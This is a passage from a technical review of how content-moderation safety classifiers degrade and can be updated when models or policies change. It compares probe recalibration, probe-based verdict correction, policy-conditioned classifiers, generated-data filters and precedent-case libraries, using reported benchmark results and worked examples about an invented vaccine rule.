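where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A threshold that flags 1% lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises the mean by one old standard deviation, the probe flags 9.2% of safe prompts. If the spread also grows by 30%, it flags about 15%. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread together accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases whose predictions they had registered in advance.

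A team would probably notice the Mistral failure from the number of flags, but the opposite failure is easier to overlook. When Shire and Kim moved from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of the instruction-following model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. False flags also fell sharply, which could look like an improvement on a dashboard, and AUROC fell by only about 0.004.

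To check for this, a team can keep a set of safe prompts, run them through the updated model and count how many reach the threshold. Shire and Kim tested several checks on 156 combinations of model update, dataset and network layer. They treated the threshold as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Counting flagged prompts correctly identified 93.6% of the damaged cases and 88.6% of the undamaged ones.

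An AUROC rule detected only 1.9% of the damaged cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative score distributions, detected 96.6% but cleared only 54.3% of the undamaged cases. The test reacts to changes anywhere in the distribution, including many that don't affect how many prompts reach the threshold.

Developers can use the same safe prompts to choose a new threshold, without new labels. In nine of the tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It did not always restore detection. In the worst case, the probe caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% after the reset.

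The stored prompts must still count as safe under the current policy. If a new rule forbids some of them, the team has to remove those before choosing the threshold. Otherwise, correct flags on newly banned prompts will count as false positives, and the reset may raise the threshold to avoid them.

Some updates cause less damage than this. In the first part of the study, where most tests replaced a base model with an instruction-following version, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second part, where most models already followed instructions before the update, it doubled in two of nine tests and more than halved in one. The two parts also presented prompts in different formats, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference. All the models were open and had at most nine billion parameters. A classifier that processes the text with its own frozen weights does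 not have this problem.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

Sandoval and Topcu use probes to estimate when a safety classifier's verdict conflicts with the policy of the company using it. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), then corrects the verdict without changing the classifier.

It relies on the fact that many safety classifiers are language models with further training. Their internal activations may contain information that matters under the company's policy, even if the classifier doesn't use it for its own verdict. RCV works in four steps:

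1. The company collects examples of its classifier's verdicts, and experts or a language model label the same items under the company's policy.
2. RCV trains one probe on the items that the classifier called safe and another on those it called unsafe. Each probe learns to recognise verdicts that disagree with the policy labels.
3. RCV calibrates each probe on further labelled items, so that about 70% of the verdicts given a score of 0.7 are in fact correct.
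4. For each new item, the probe for that verdict estimates the probability that the verdict is correct. If this is below 0.5, RCV reverses the verdict.

The two verdicts, which Sandoval and Topcu call regimes, have separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Separate probes matched the policy labels more often than a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons.

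Sandoval and Topcu tested RCV with three classifiers on two datasets, using GPT-5-Nano's labels as the standard. Agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations, including from 86.4% to 92.6% for Llama Guard 3 on one dataset. RCV caught 70% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed, but the share of safe items blocked also rose, from 4.9% to 8.0%.

The study also tested a clause that two of the classifiers had never learned. It treats an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contains nothing harmful yet. On one dataset, the share of violations the two classifiers caught was about 12 points lower for this clause than for the rules they had learned. With RCV, the gap was no more than 1.8 points. This is the study's closest test of a changed harm standard, but it covers only one clause.

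RCV also reproduces the labeller's mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu compared the results with human labels instead, agreement rose in four combinations but fell in two. The larger fall was for WildGuard, from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard had been trained on some of the same data, which probably inflated the first figure, but RCV still moved its judgements away from people's and towards GPT-5-Nano's.

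The same estimates can also be used to monitor for stale judgements without new labels. RCV counts the verdicts that have a low probability of being correct and raises an alarm if the number stays above its usual level. To test this, Sandoval and Topcu kept ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then gradually added one at a time to Llama Guard 3's traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic, by which time about 420 such items would have arrived. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores detected the change in all 100 runs too, slightly later but with no false alarms.

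After an alarm, the team labels 300 recent items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. It accepts the update if detection and wrongful blocking are each no more than five points worse than before the drift. If not, it labels more items, up to 1,200 for refitting, before fine-tuning the classifier itself. In 79 of 100 trials the probes passed without fine-tuning, usually with 600 labels. But passing is a modest standard, since detection improved in only 44 of those 79 trials and the median gain was 1.4 points.

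These trials simulated content drift while the policy stayed the same. RCV's monitor can't detect standard drift because its probes were trained on labels made under the old policy. If the policy changes but the traffic doesn't, the activations and estimates stay the same, so the monitor raises no alarm.

When the policy changes, the team therefore has to start the update itself. It relabels examples under the new policy and refits the probes, which needs only an ordinary processor once the activations have been saved. The new probes can also estimate how out of date the unchanged classifier is. Suppose it passes 95% of items and blocks 5%, and the new probes put the average chance of error at 2% for passed items and 30% for blocked ones. The estimated error rate is then

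0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

This figure is reliable only if the probes are well calibrated on current traffic, so experts still need to label a sample to check it.

The team also needs access to the classifier's internal activations, which many commercial services don't provide. Sandoval and Topcu tried probes that used only the classifier's confidence score. With Llama Guard 3, these caught 22% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed, compared with 70% for the full method. From the score alone, many missed violations look like confident, correct "safe" verdicts.

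## Giving the classifier the current policy as text

A policy-conditioned classifier receives the policy as text with every item, so its owner can change a rule by editing the text, without collecting new labels. This works only if the classifier's verdict depends on the policy text, and in published tests that dependence is often weak.

### From an edited sentence to a new verdict

A request to such a classifier contains the policy, the content to judge and an instruction about the form of the answer. Shieldstral, a small classifier that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, has a particularly simple format. The developer supplies an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image (technical report *Shieldstral*, 2026).

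The model then calculates a number for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Shieldstral uses only the numbers for "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a score:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

With the standard threshold, the classifier flags the content if the score s is above 0.5. The score depends only on the gap between the two numbers. A gap of 1.5 in favour of "yes" gives 0.82, and the same gap in favour of "no" gives 0.18.

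The question and the content pass through the same weights together, so changing the question can change the gap for the same post. An edit changes the verdict only if it moves the gap past zero. If it only reduces the gap from 1.5 to 0.5, the score falls to 0.62 and the platform still removes the post. When the verdict stays the same, comparing the scores before and after the edit shows whether the edit had too little effect or none.

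### An invented health rule

Suppose version 1 of a platform's policy contains this rule: "A post violates this policy if it says that a vaccine causes heart problems." This post by a parent violates version 1: "The second dose gave my son myocarditis. The doctor says it's rare, and he's recovering well."

Version 2 keeps the rule and adds a sentence: "Exception: a post is allowed if it describes myocarditis in a specific person after vaccination and does not tell others to refuse the vaccine." The parent's post is now allowed, so a classifier that follows the policy should flag it under version 1 and pass it under version 2, without any change to its weights.

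The policy's owner could easily have written an edit that fails:

| Edit to version 1 | Verdict on the parent's post | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow reasonable discussion of side effects." | Unpredictable | Nothing defines "reasonable", so the model has to rely on what looked harmful in its training data |
| "Remove such claims only if they are misleading." | Unpredictable | The answer depends on medical evidence that the policy doesn't contain |
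| "Exception: statements by health authorities." | Still violating | The parent is not a health authority |
| The exception from version 2, beside an older clause against "posts that could discourage vaccination" | Possibly still violating | The exception does not apply to the older clause |

In the last two rows, a classifier that flags the post may be following the policy perfectly. The mistake is in the policy's wording, so a better model would not correct it.

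Words such as "false" and "misleading" are a particular problem in health policies. CoPE, another policy-conditioned classifier, was trained only on policies that did not require it to judge whether a claim was true or what its author intended. A health policy for such a model should instead name the banned claims, as Meta's list of about 80 COVID-19 claims did. Someone then has to edit the list whenever the evidence changes.

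### Reasoning first or answering at once

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Anyone may download and modify its two versions, which have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool on labelling tasks, each with a policy, and rewarded it for matching the judgements of human experts.

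When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it after seeing which risks occur in practice. Changing the policy is faster than retraining a classifier, but the safety reasoning takes considerable computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches.

In OpenAI's own test, gpt-oss-safeguard received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the golden set on all of them. By this measure, a model that is right 95% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 77%. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard beat gpt-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model.

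The results on public data were closer. gpt-oss-safeguard did slightly better on a 2022 moderation dataset, for which OpenAI had to adapt one policy because of later changes. On ToxicChat, a collection of questions to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking was marginally better. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

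CoPE outputs its classification as a single token, 0 or 1, with no explanation. It has nine billion parameters and runs in less than 0.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The company Zentropi built it with Stanford researchers by adding a small set of trained weights to Google's Gemma 2.

*CoPE* calls the training method contradictory example training. The training data contain the same post several times, each time with a different policy and the label that policy requires. If a post violates half of the policies that accompany it, a model that ignores the policy can do no better than a score of 0.5, but one that uses it can get every label right.

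To make the contradictions, the developers wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and then four stricter or more lenient versions of each policy. In some areas they also made three to five small variants of each version, for example by removing one group from a list of protected groups.

The method fails if the policies are vague, because the model can then do well by guessing what most people would find offensive. The developers therefore tested their wording with a procedure they call binocular labelling:

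1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An automated moderation tool labels the same posts under both texts.
3. People review only the posts whose two labels differ, and use them to find the ambiguous wording.
4. The person revises the draft and repeats the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

On its developers' test sets, CoPE scored an F1 of 91% for hate speech, against 87% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose OpenAI model. The two tied at 88% on self-harm. Both did worst on harassment, where CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%. They also tied at 84% on Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset.

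The test policies were new to CoPE, but most were variants of policies it had seen in training. The results are therefore better evidence that it can apply stricter or looser versions of familiar rules than that it can apply rules about unfamiliar harms. The developers tested it only in English.

Shieldstral is smaller still, with three billion parameters. It runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Mistral doesn't offer it as an online service, so users have to run it themselves, as Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains.

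Mistral trained it on about 54 million examples. A language model generated 4.4 million of these by rewriting harmless texts so that each would violate one category but not a closely related one. For example, a text about setting fire to a house might appear once with a question about violence and the answer "yes", and again with a question about a related category and the answer "no". In a validation test on unfamiliar categories, an early version trained only on public data had an F1 of 61.1%. Adding the generated examples raised the F1 to 84.4%.

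The finished Shieldstral model scored 91.3% on Mistral's adaptability test, compared with 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. The test kept each question fixed and changed the content, so it shows that Shieldstral can distinguish related harms, which is useful when a rule is narrow. Testing whether it can adapt to a rule change would require keeping the content fixed and changing the policy.

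### One image under different rules

PolicyShiftBench, an image test that Song and colleagues published in July 2026, gives the classifier its policies in the prompt. It has 2,000 items, with an average of 7.55 prompts per image. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each category of risk, and an image violates the prompt if any of the seven blocks it. One nudity policy permits nudity in a medical or educational setting, while another, written for families, blocks it in every setting. The correct answer for an anatomy photograph therefore depends on which of the two the prompt contains.

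The Policy Shift Score measures whether a model changes its answer when it should. For one image and one category of risk, let B be the number of prompts that block the image and P the number that allow it. Each blocking prompt forms a pair with each allowing prompt, and a pair counts only if the model answers both correctly:

score for the image and category = correct pairs / (B × P)

The final figure is the average of these scores. Suppose two prompts require blocking an image and three allow it, which makes six pairs. A model that gets one of the blocking prompts and all three allowing prompts right has three correct pairs and scores 50%. A model that always blocks the image scores zero.

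Guessing at random on each prompt would get both halves of a pair right about 25% of the time. The six specialised safety models did worse, scoring 2% to 11%.

| Model | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.4% | 1.6% | 0.28 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 51.6% | 10.5% | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 52.6% | 4.8% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 62.1% | 27.4% | 0.54 |
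| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 |

PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own model, which they made from Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. They first trained it on prompts in which the order and names of the policies varied at random, so that it could not learn, say, that the first policy always concerned nudity. They then trained it on matched prompts for the same image, one that blocks it and one that allows it, with an additional loss:

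max(0, m − [score(violating | blocking prompt) − score(violating | allowing prompt)])

Here m is the gap the developers want between the two scores. If m is 1 and the blocking prompt scores 2.0 while the other scores 1.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero once the blocking prompt's score is at least one point higher than the other.

The improvement in the second stage depended on this loss. With it, the model's average F1 rose from 72.9% to 76.9%. When Song and colleagues trained on the matched prompts without it, F1 fell to 59.2%. The training therefore had to compare the two answers, not just include more examples of changed policies.

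PolicyShiftGuard's lead is smaller on new rules. It was 86.3% accurate on the half of the test that uses policies from the families it was trained on. On the other half, which uses policies that Song and colleagues kept out of training, its accuracy fell to 69.9%, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78.3%. It still had the higher Policy Shift Score on those policies, 70.4% against 55.9%. A real rule change is more like the second half, so a team should not expect to match the overall figures in the table. The test policies were also short, structured and in English.

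Reasoning before answering raised the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, from 4.4% to 17.8%, but increased the time per item from 0.09 to 20 seconds. Versions of PolicyShiftGuard trained to reason did worse than those trained to answer immediately.

The same weakness appears in text classifiers. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compared safety classifiers with the general-purpose models they were built from. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.77 under a familiar policy and 0.65 under an unfamiliar one about financial services. The general-purpose Llama model's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. Safety training seems to have made Llama Guard dependent on the policies in its training data.

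Liu and colleagues address this by varying the policy during training. They delete one to five categories at random, or have a language model edit a definition so that a permitted question becomes a violation. On the financial policy, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.71 after ordinary safety training. A two-billion-parameter model improved from 0.75 to 0.80, but it had scored 0.81 before any safety training.

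The edits only ever made the policy stricter for a given question. When Liu and colleagues deleted categories from a violating example's policy, they always kept at least one that the example violated. The model therefore had no examples in which an exception makes a violation acceptable, as version 2 of the vaccine rule requires.

### More detail, mostly the same verdicts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the September 2026 study of Bluesky posts, varied how much of the policy the models received. The shortest version contained 242 words of label definitions. The full version added 1,574 words on the reasons for the rules and 1,198 on how to apply them. Between 95% and 96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same across the versions.

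On a random sample of posts, however, the more detailed instructions roughly halved the share that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Most verdicts can stay the same despite this drop because violations are rare. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts with the short policy and only 40 of those 80 with the full one, it drops half of its flags, but 96% of its verdicts are unchanged.

The stable verdicts may mean that the models are robust. The longer text explains the same rules, so a model that understood the short definitions should already have judged most posts correctly. Human annotators found violations in only 2.7% of the random sample, and many of the other posts would presumably be harmless under any sensible policy.

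Alternatively, the models may rely mainly on a general sense of harm from their training and make little use of the text. When asked for the rules behind each decision, the open model Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. But some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and the rule a model cites is not necessarily the one that determined its verdict.

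The improvement in F1 shows that the models made some use of the details. The study never changed a rule, so it can't show how much, and it leaves the effect of policy changes as an open question. A clearer test would reverse one rule and score only the posts whose correct label depends on it. If 95% of those verdicts stayed the same, the model would be ignoring the change. PolicyShiftBench comes close to this test, and its results support the second reading for most of the models it covers.

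The Bluesky study also gave the full policy to two specialised safety models. Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts, up from 0.14 with its own categories, but the general-purpose Llama 4 reached 0.44. Shieldstral caught 96% of the violations but flagged 34% of all posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. Mistral designed it for short questions, so it may have been poorly suited to a policy of about 3,000 words. A higher threshold might have removed many of the false flags.

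### What each verdict costs

The model has to process the policy again for every item, so a longer policy takes more time. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 judged about 61 posts a minute with the label definitions alone and 49 with the full policy. Bluesky's policy is fairly short, while TikTok's has about 10,600 words and Meta's about 26,300.

Commercial models charge for this extra text. Judging the study's 4,000 posts with Gemini 3.5 cost between $26 and $49, depending on the length of the policy. At that rate, a platform with a million posts a day would pay roughly $6,500 to $12,000 daily. To reduce delay, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while users see the output, and intervenes if it finds something unsafe.

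A team can instead split a long policy into short questions, which suits a model like Shieldstral, but each added question can cause more harmless posts to be flagged. Suppose a policy bans 80 claims and the team asks about each one separately. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts on each question, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.995^80, or 33%, of harmless posts overall.

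Small changes in wording can also make language models' moderation decisions inconsistent, according to earlier research cited in *CoPE*. An editor who tidies up a policy's prose may therefore unintentionally change how a rule is enforced. Even after a purely stylistic edit, the team should compare verdicts under the old and new texts, much as binocular labelling does.

### Training a small filter from the written policy

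Policy-Aligned Moderation, or PAM, uses the written policy to generate training data for a small classifier, which then no longer needs the text. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2026), in *PAM*, describe a process that needs no manual labelling, although people review some of the instructions:

1. The developers divide the policy into separate rules.
2. Language models write questions that users might ask about each rule, including some that touch on it only indirectly.
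3. Other models write answers that comply with the rule and answers that break it. The developers use models without safety training for many of the violations, because ordinary assistants often refuse to write them.
4. Three language models score each answer from 1, a severe violation, to 5, full compliance. The average becomes the training label.
5. The developers train a model with two billion parameters to predict the scores, with a separate output for each rule.

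The resulting filter takes about 0.01 seconds per answer, compared with 1.17 seconds for gpt-oss-safeguard with reasoning. At those speeds, the filter would process a million answers in less than three hours, and gpt-oss-safeguard would take about 325 hours.

Fatehkia and colleagues compared the two on four policies, using people's ratings as the standard. The filter had the higher F1 on respect for vegan diets, 0.88 against 0.77, and on cultural alignment, 0.54 against 0.43. Its score was lower on content for children under 13, at 0.63 against 0.69. On limits to medical advice the two were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, while DynaGuard, another policy-conditioned classifier, reached 0.82. The small filter's speed therefore came with little loss of accuracy, at least on policies its developers had trained it for.

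PAM is designed for policies that rarely change. After training, editing the policy text has no effect on the filter. For version 2 of the vaccine rule, the team would have to generate posts on both sides of the new exception, rescore the old examples for that rule and retrain the filter. The team could keep the examples for unchanged rules.

Until the new filter is ready, the team could send posts about vaccines and the heart to a policy-conditioned classifier. Those posts would take longer to classify, but version 2 could apply to them from its first day, provided tests had already shown that the classifier follows the new exception.

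## Updating the examples a classifier compares against

Moderators can sometimes show a rule through examples more easily than they can write it down. An exception for posts about myocarditis "in a specific person" leaves unclear whether it covers a post about three cousins, but moderators' decisions on a few dozen such posts show which ones they think it covers. A classifier with a precedent library can use those judgements directly, and moderators can change its verdicts by relabelling the cases.

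### Examples that a language model reads

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe an early system of this kind in *Class-RAG*. They built it at Meta and tested it on requests to image generators. An embedding model first converts the request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search then finds the two nearest examples in a library of safe requests and the two nearest in a library of unsafe ones. Each example has a label and a short explanation. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters reads the request and the four examples, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

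If the classifier lets through a new kind of harmful request, engineers can add examples of it to the unsafe library. Chen and colleagues call this "semantic hotfixing". The change takes effect within minutes to hours, whereas retraining typically takes days to weeks.

A hotfix works only if the language model follows the examples. To test this, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The classifier flagged 99.5% of the safe requests, as the reversed examples required, but passed only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama's safety training. A classifier like this would easily adopt a new ban but might mostly ignore a new exemption. A real exemption would be an easier test because it would come with new explanations and would not contradict the whole library.

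*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) found similar resistance in small language models not specially trained to use retrieved examples. Given eight hate-speech examples with correct labels, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 66.8% of new posts correctly. Given eight examples with reversed labels, it applied the reversed label to only 46.3% of posts, which is no better than chance.

### Letting the cases vote

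A system can avoid this resistance if the retrieved cases directly determine the verdict. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses a vote among the memes nearest to a new one. Each hateful meme counts as +1 and each benign one as −1, multiplied by its similarity to the new meme, and a positive total means "hateful". Engineers can add memes to the database without retraining anything. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) uses the same vote for memes unlike those in its training data.

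CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues built at Xiaohongshu, gives each case one vote but restricts which cases may vote:

1. An extractor called NoteCap condenses the post, including any text in images and speech in videos, into a fixed set of fields. These contain six to eight passages copied word for word, a summary of the main claim, the topic and subtopic, and the type of expression, such as a complaint.
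2. An embedding model converts these fields into a list of numbers.
3. A search finds the 16 nearest of the library's 40,000 cases.
4. Each of those cases votes for its own label if its similarity to the post, s_i, is at least as high as that case's own threshold, τ_i.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the system picks the one whose voters are more similar to the post on average. If they tie on that too, or if no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

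Before adding a case, the team tries several similarity thresholds on a separate set of labelled posts and picks one that catches violating posts without flagging too many safe ones. A case whose harm is only implied gets a higher threshold, so it affects the classification only of posts that closely resemble it.

Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts and then froze it. General-purpose language models could do the same extraction, but their output varied from run to run. Over five runs, the five nearest cases changed for between 8% and 23% of posts with the three general-purpose models they tested, and for none with NoteCap.

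### An invented vote

Consider again the parent who wrote that a second vaccine dose gave their son myocarditis. The post broke version 1 of the invented health policy, and version 2 exempts it. Suppose the search finds these five cases:

| Past case | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? | Label under version 1 | Label under version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A mother describes her daughter's myocarditis after a vaccine | 0.91 | 0.85 | Yes | Violating | Safe |
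| 2. A man describes his brother's myocarditis after a vaccine | 0.88 | 0.85 | Yes | Violating | Safe |
| 3. A post hints that vaccines are behind a rise in heart attacks | 0.86 | 0.90 | No | Violating | Violating |
| 4. A father describes his son's fever after a vaccine | 0.84 | 0.80 | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| 5. A post tells parents to refuse a vaccine because it damages hearts | 0.80 | 0.75 | Yes | Violating | Violating |

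Under version 1, the system flags the parent's post by three votes to one. Once moderators relabel cases 1 and 2 as safe, it passes the post by three votes to one.

If they relabel only case 1, the vote is tied at two each. The safe cases have a higher average similarity (0.875 versus 0.84), so the post still passes. The meme detectors' vote has no thresholds, so case 3 would also count, and the violating cases would win by 2.54 to 1.75.

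*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) provides independent evidence for making past cases binding. The study covered moderation in three Reddit communities and toxicity ratings by two groups of people. In one condition, a language model judged each item using written guidelines. In the other, it chose which of 15 similar past cases applied, and the outcomes of those cases determined the verdict. Using past cases was 21 to 33 percentage points more accurate in four of the five groups.

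In the same four groups, people using the same two methods gained 16 to 23 points from the cases. When they saw the cases but could decide freely, they did not do significantly better than people using the guidelines. In the fifth group, a Reddit community with lenient moderators, people who decided freely beat those using the guidelines by 20 points, while binding cases brought no significant gain. In this study, a person or a model also checked whether each case applied, whereas CaseLaw uses a similarity threshold.

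### Testing CaseLaw on a changed policy

Lu and colleagues compared CaseLaw with other methods on their 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts, before and after the exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of them. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four risk levels, and what each method was given after the change.

| Method | Before (precision / recall) | After (precision / recall) | Policy or labels after the change |
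|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without examples | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% | Policy information in the prompt |
| Language model with fixed examples | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% | Examples with their old labels |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% | Not stated |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% | Policy information; new labels not stated |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% | New labels for affected cases |

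CaseLaw lost less than two points on average, while Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model lost 11 to 14. However, Lu and colleagues do not say whether either of those two received the new labels. Class-RAG's recall was 66.1%, within the 63% to 67% expected if it had kept giving its old answers, by the same rough estimate used earlier for the fine-tuned model.

This result has two possible explanations. Class-RAG's library may have kept its old labels, in which case the experiment compares an updated system with an outdated one. Or the library may have had new labels that the language model did not follow. The second is plausible because all four new rules were exemptions, which require the system to pass content it once classified as unsafe, and Class-RAG did this badly in Meta's test. A fair comparison would relabel Class-RAG's library and fine-tune the other model on the revised labels.

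The experiment also provides little evidence about stricter rules, because the exemptions could only lower a post's risk level, and none banned anything new or added a category. They covered emotional posts without antagonism, constructive views on relations between men and women, legal education, and factual discussion of one individual.

CaseLaw's averages obscure a decline in its accuracy on high-risk posts, where mistakes matter most. It failed to identify 9.9% of these posts as high-risk before the change and 16.2% afterwards. One possible cause is that newly exempted cases outvoted violating cases that resembled them, which would make the exemptions wider in practice than as written.

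Xiaohongshu built the system, wrote the policy, labelled the posts, and tested a policy change in only one area of harm. CaseLaw also did well on a public set of image-generation requests and on comments from three Reddit communities, but the rules did not change in those tests.

Much of CaseLaw's accuracy comes from NoteCap. On a smaller set of 2,000 posts, voting on embeddings of the raw posts gave precision and recall between 65% and 69%. With NoteCap's fields, both were between 85% and 88%. A platform without a similar extractor should therefore not expect results like Xiaohongshu's, even with a well-labelled library.

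The frozen extractor can also become outdated. NoteCap selects passages that seem relevant to a possible risk, and it learned what to select before the rule changed. Suppose a similar extractor kept the parent's words about myocarditis but dropped "my son". The post would then look much like a general claim that vaccines cause myocarditis, and relabelling the examples could not reliably separate the two.

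### What relabelling costs

When Xiaohongshu revises a policy, moderators search its library for cases with embeddings similar to those of a batch of typical posts. They also search for keywords, such as the people or subjects the rule concerns. They then read the results, update the labels and written reasons, and save a versioned list of what they changed. The embeddings stay the same because the cases have not changed. If the company later reverses the policy, as Meta did with its ban on "man-made" claims, the team can use the saved versions to find and restore the old labels.

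Lu and colleagues do not report how many cases they relabelled for the experiment. If the same share of labels changed in the library as in the whole dataset, they relabelled about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases. At one minute per case, that would take 133 hours. If the search also returned one unaffected case for every affected one, moderators would need 267 hours, or about 13 hours each for a team of 20.

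Updating a precedent library requires much the same labels as fine-tuning a classifier, so the main saving is not having to train and release a new model. A team can also start with the cases that affect the most posts, and each correction takes effect as soon as it reaches the library.

In the experiment, moderators had already labelled every post under both policies, so they did not have to search for the affected cases. A real search will miss some. Suppose nine cases vote on a post, a new exemption covers all nine, and the search had a 20% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the old label keeps its majority about 2% of the time. If the chance of missing each case is 40%, this rises to 27%. The real risk is probably higher, because a search tends to miss cases that resemble each other, such as posts using the same slang, and similar cases vote on the same posts.

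Some thresholds may also need updating. The team chose each one using posts labelled under the old policy, so a threshold that suited a case as a violation may be too low or too high once the new policy treats the case as safe. Recalibrating it requires posts with new labels, which should be separate from both the library and the golden set used for the final test. If a test post is also in the library, the search will match the post to itself and make the system look more accurate than it is.

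### Harms with no precedent

A new harm has no cases in the library at first, and missing examples can make a classifier perform much worse. Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG on an unfamiliar collection of image requests. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Class-RAG scored 0.229 with its original library and 0.791 after they added 1,691 examples from this and another outside collection.

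Even a fraction of the examples helped. In a harder version of the test, which included requests with typing errors and other disguises, 212 added examples raised the average score from 0.235 to 0.501. All 1,691 raised it to 0.677. But many of the examples came from the same collection as the test requests, so they were unusually good matches. A team that writes its own examples of a new harm will probably gain less.

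Class-RAG always retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples, even if they match poorly. CaseLaw can instead send a post to a person when no case is close enough, which is sensible for new kinds of posts. Lu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Because they counted each referral as a missed post and average recall was 82.8%, at most about 17% of posts were referred, averaged over the four risk levels.

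Referring requests to a person does not help when a new harm looks like something familiar. A request to undress a woman in a holiday photograph may closely resemble ordinary photo-editing requests, all labelled safe. Those examples would reach their thresholds and outvote any labelled unsafe, so no person would see the request. Before a ban on nudification takes effect, moderators therefore have to add examples of the banned requests and check that they outvote similar harmless ones.

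### Crowded, wrong and outdated cases

More cases generally make the vote more accurate. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the average F1 rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 83.8% with 40,000. The balance of labels also matters. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any label dropped from 76.6% to 51.4%.

A policy change can create this imbalance. Suppose a library has 10,000 cases for each of four risk levels, and an exemption moves 8,000 of the 30,000 risky cases to "safe", drawn evenly from the three risky levels. The library then has 18,000 safe cases and about 7,300 at each other level, a ratio of roughly 2.5 to 1. In the tests, a ratio of 2 to 1 lowered F1 by two points, and a ratio of 4 to 1 lowered it by more than seven. After relabelling, the team may need to remove some safe cases or add risky ones.

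Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If moderators store ten copies of a viral post, those copies can fill ten of the sixteen places in a vote, so one mistaken judgement about the post counts ten times. When three-quarters of the library belonged to groups of near-duplicates, F1 fell to 69.5%.

One wrong entry can cause many wrongful removals. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon of police officers beating someone to Meta's bank of prohibited images, and Meta's software then automatically removed matching images. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won. The number of successful appeals triggered an alert to engineers, but a month later Meta had still not removed the cartoon from the bank. It stayed there until the Board took up the case.

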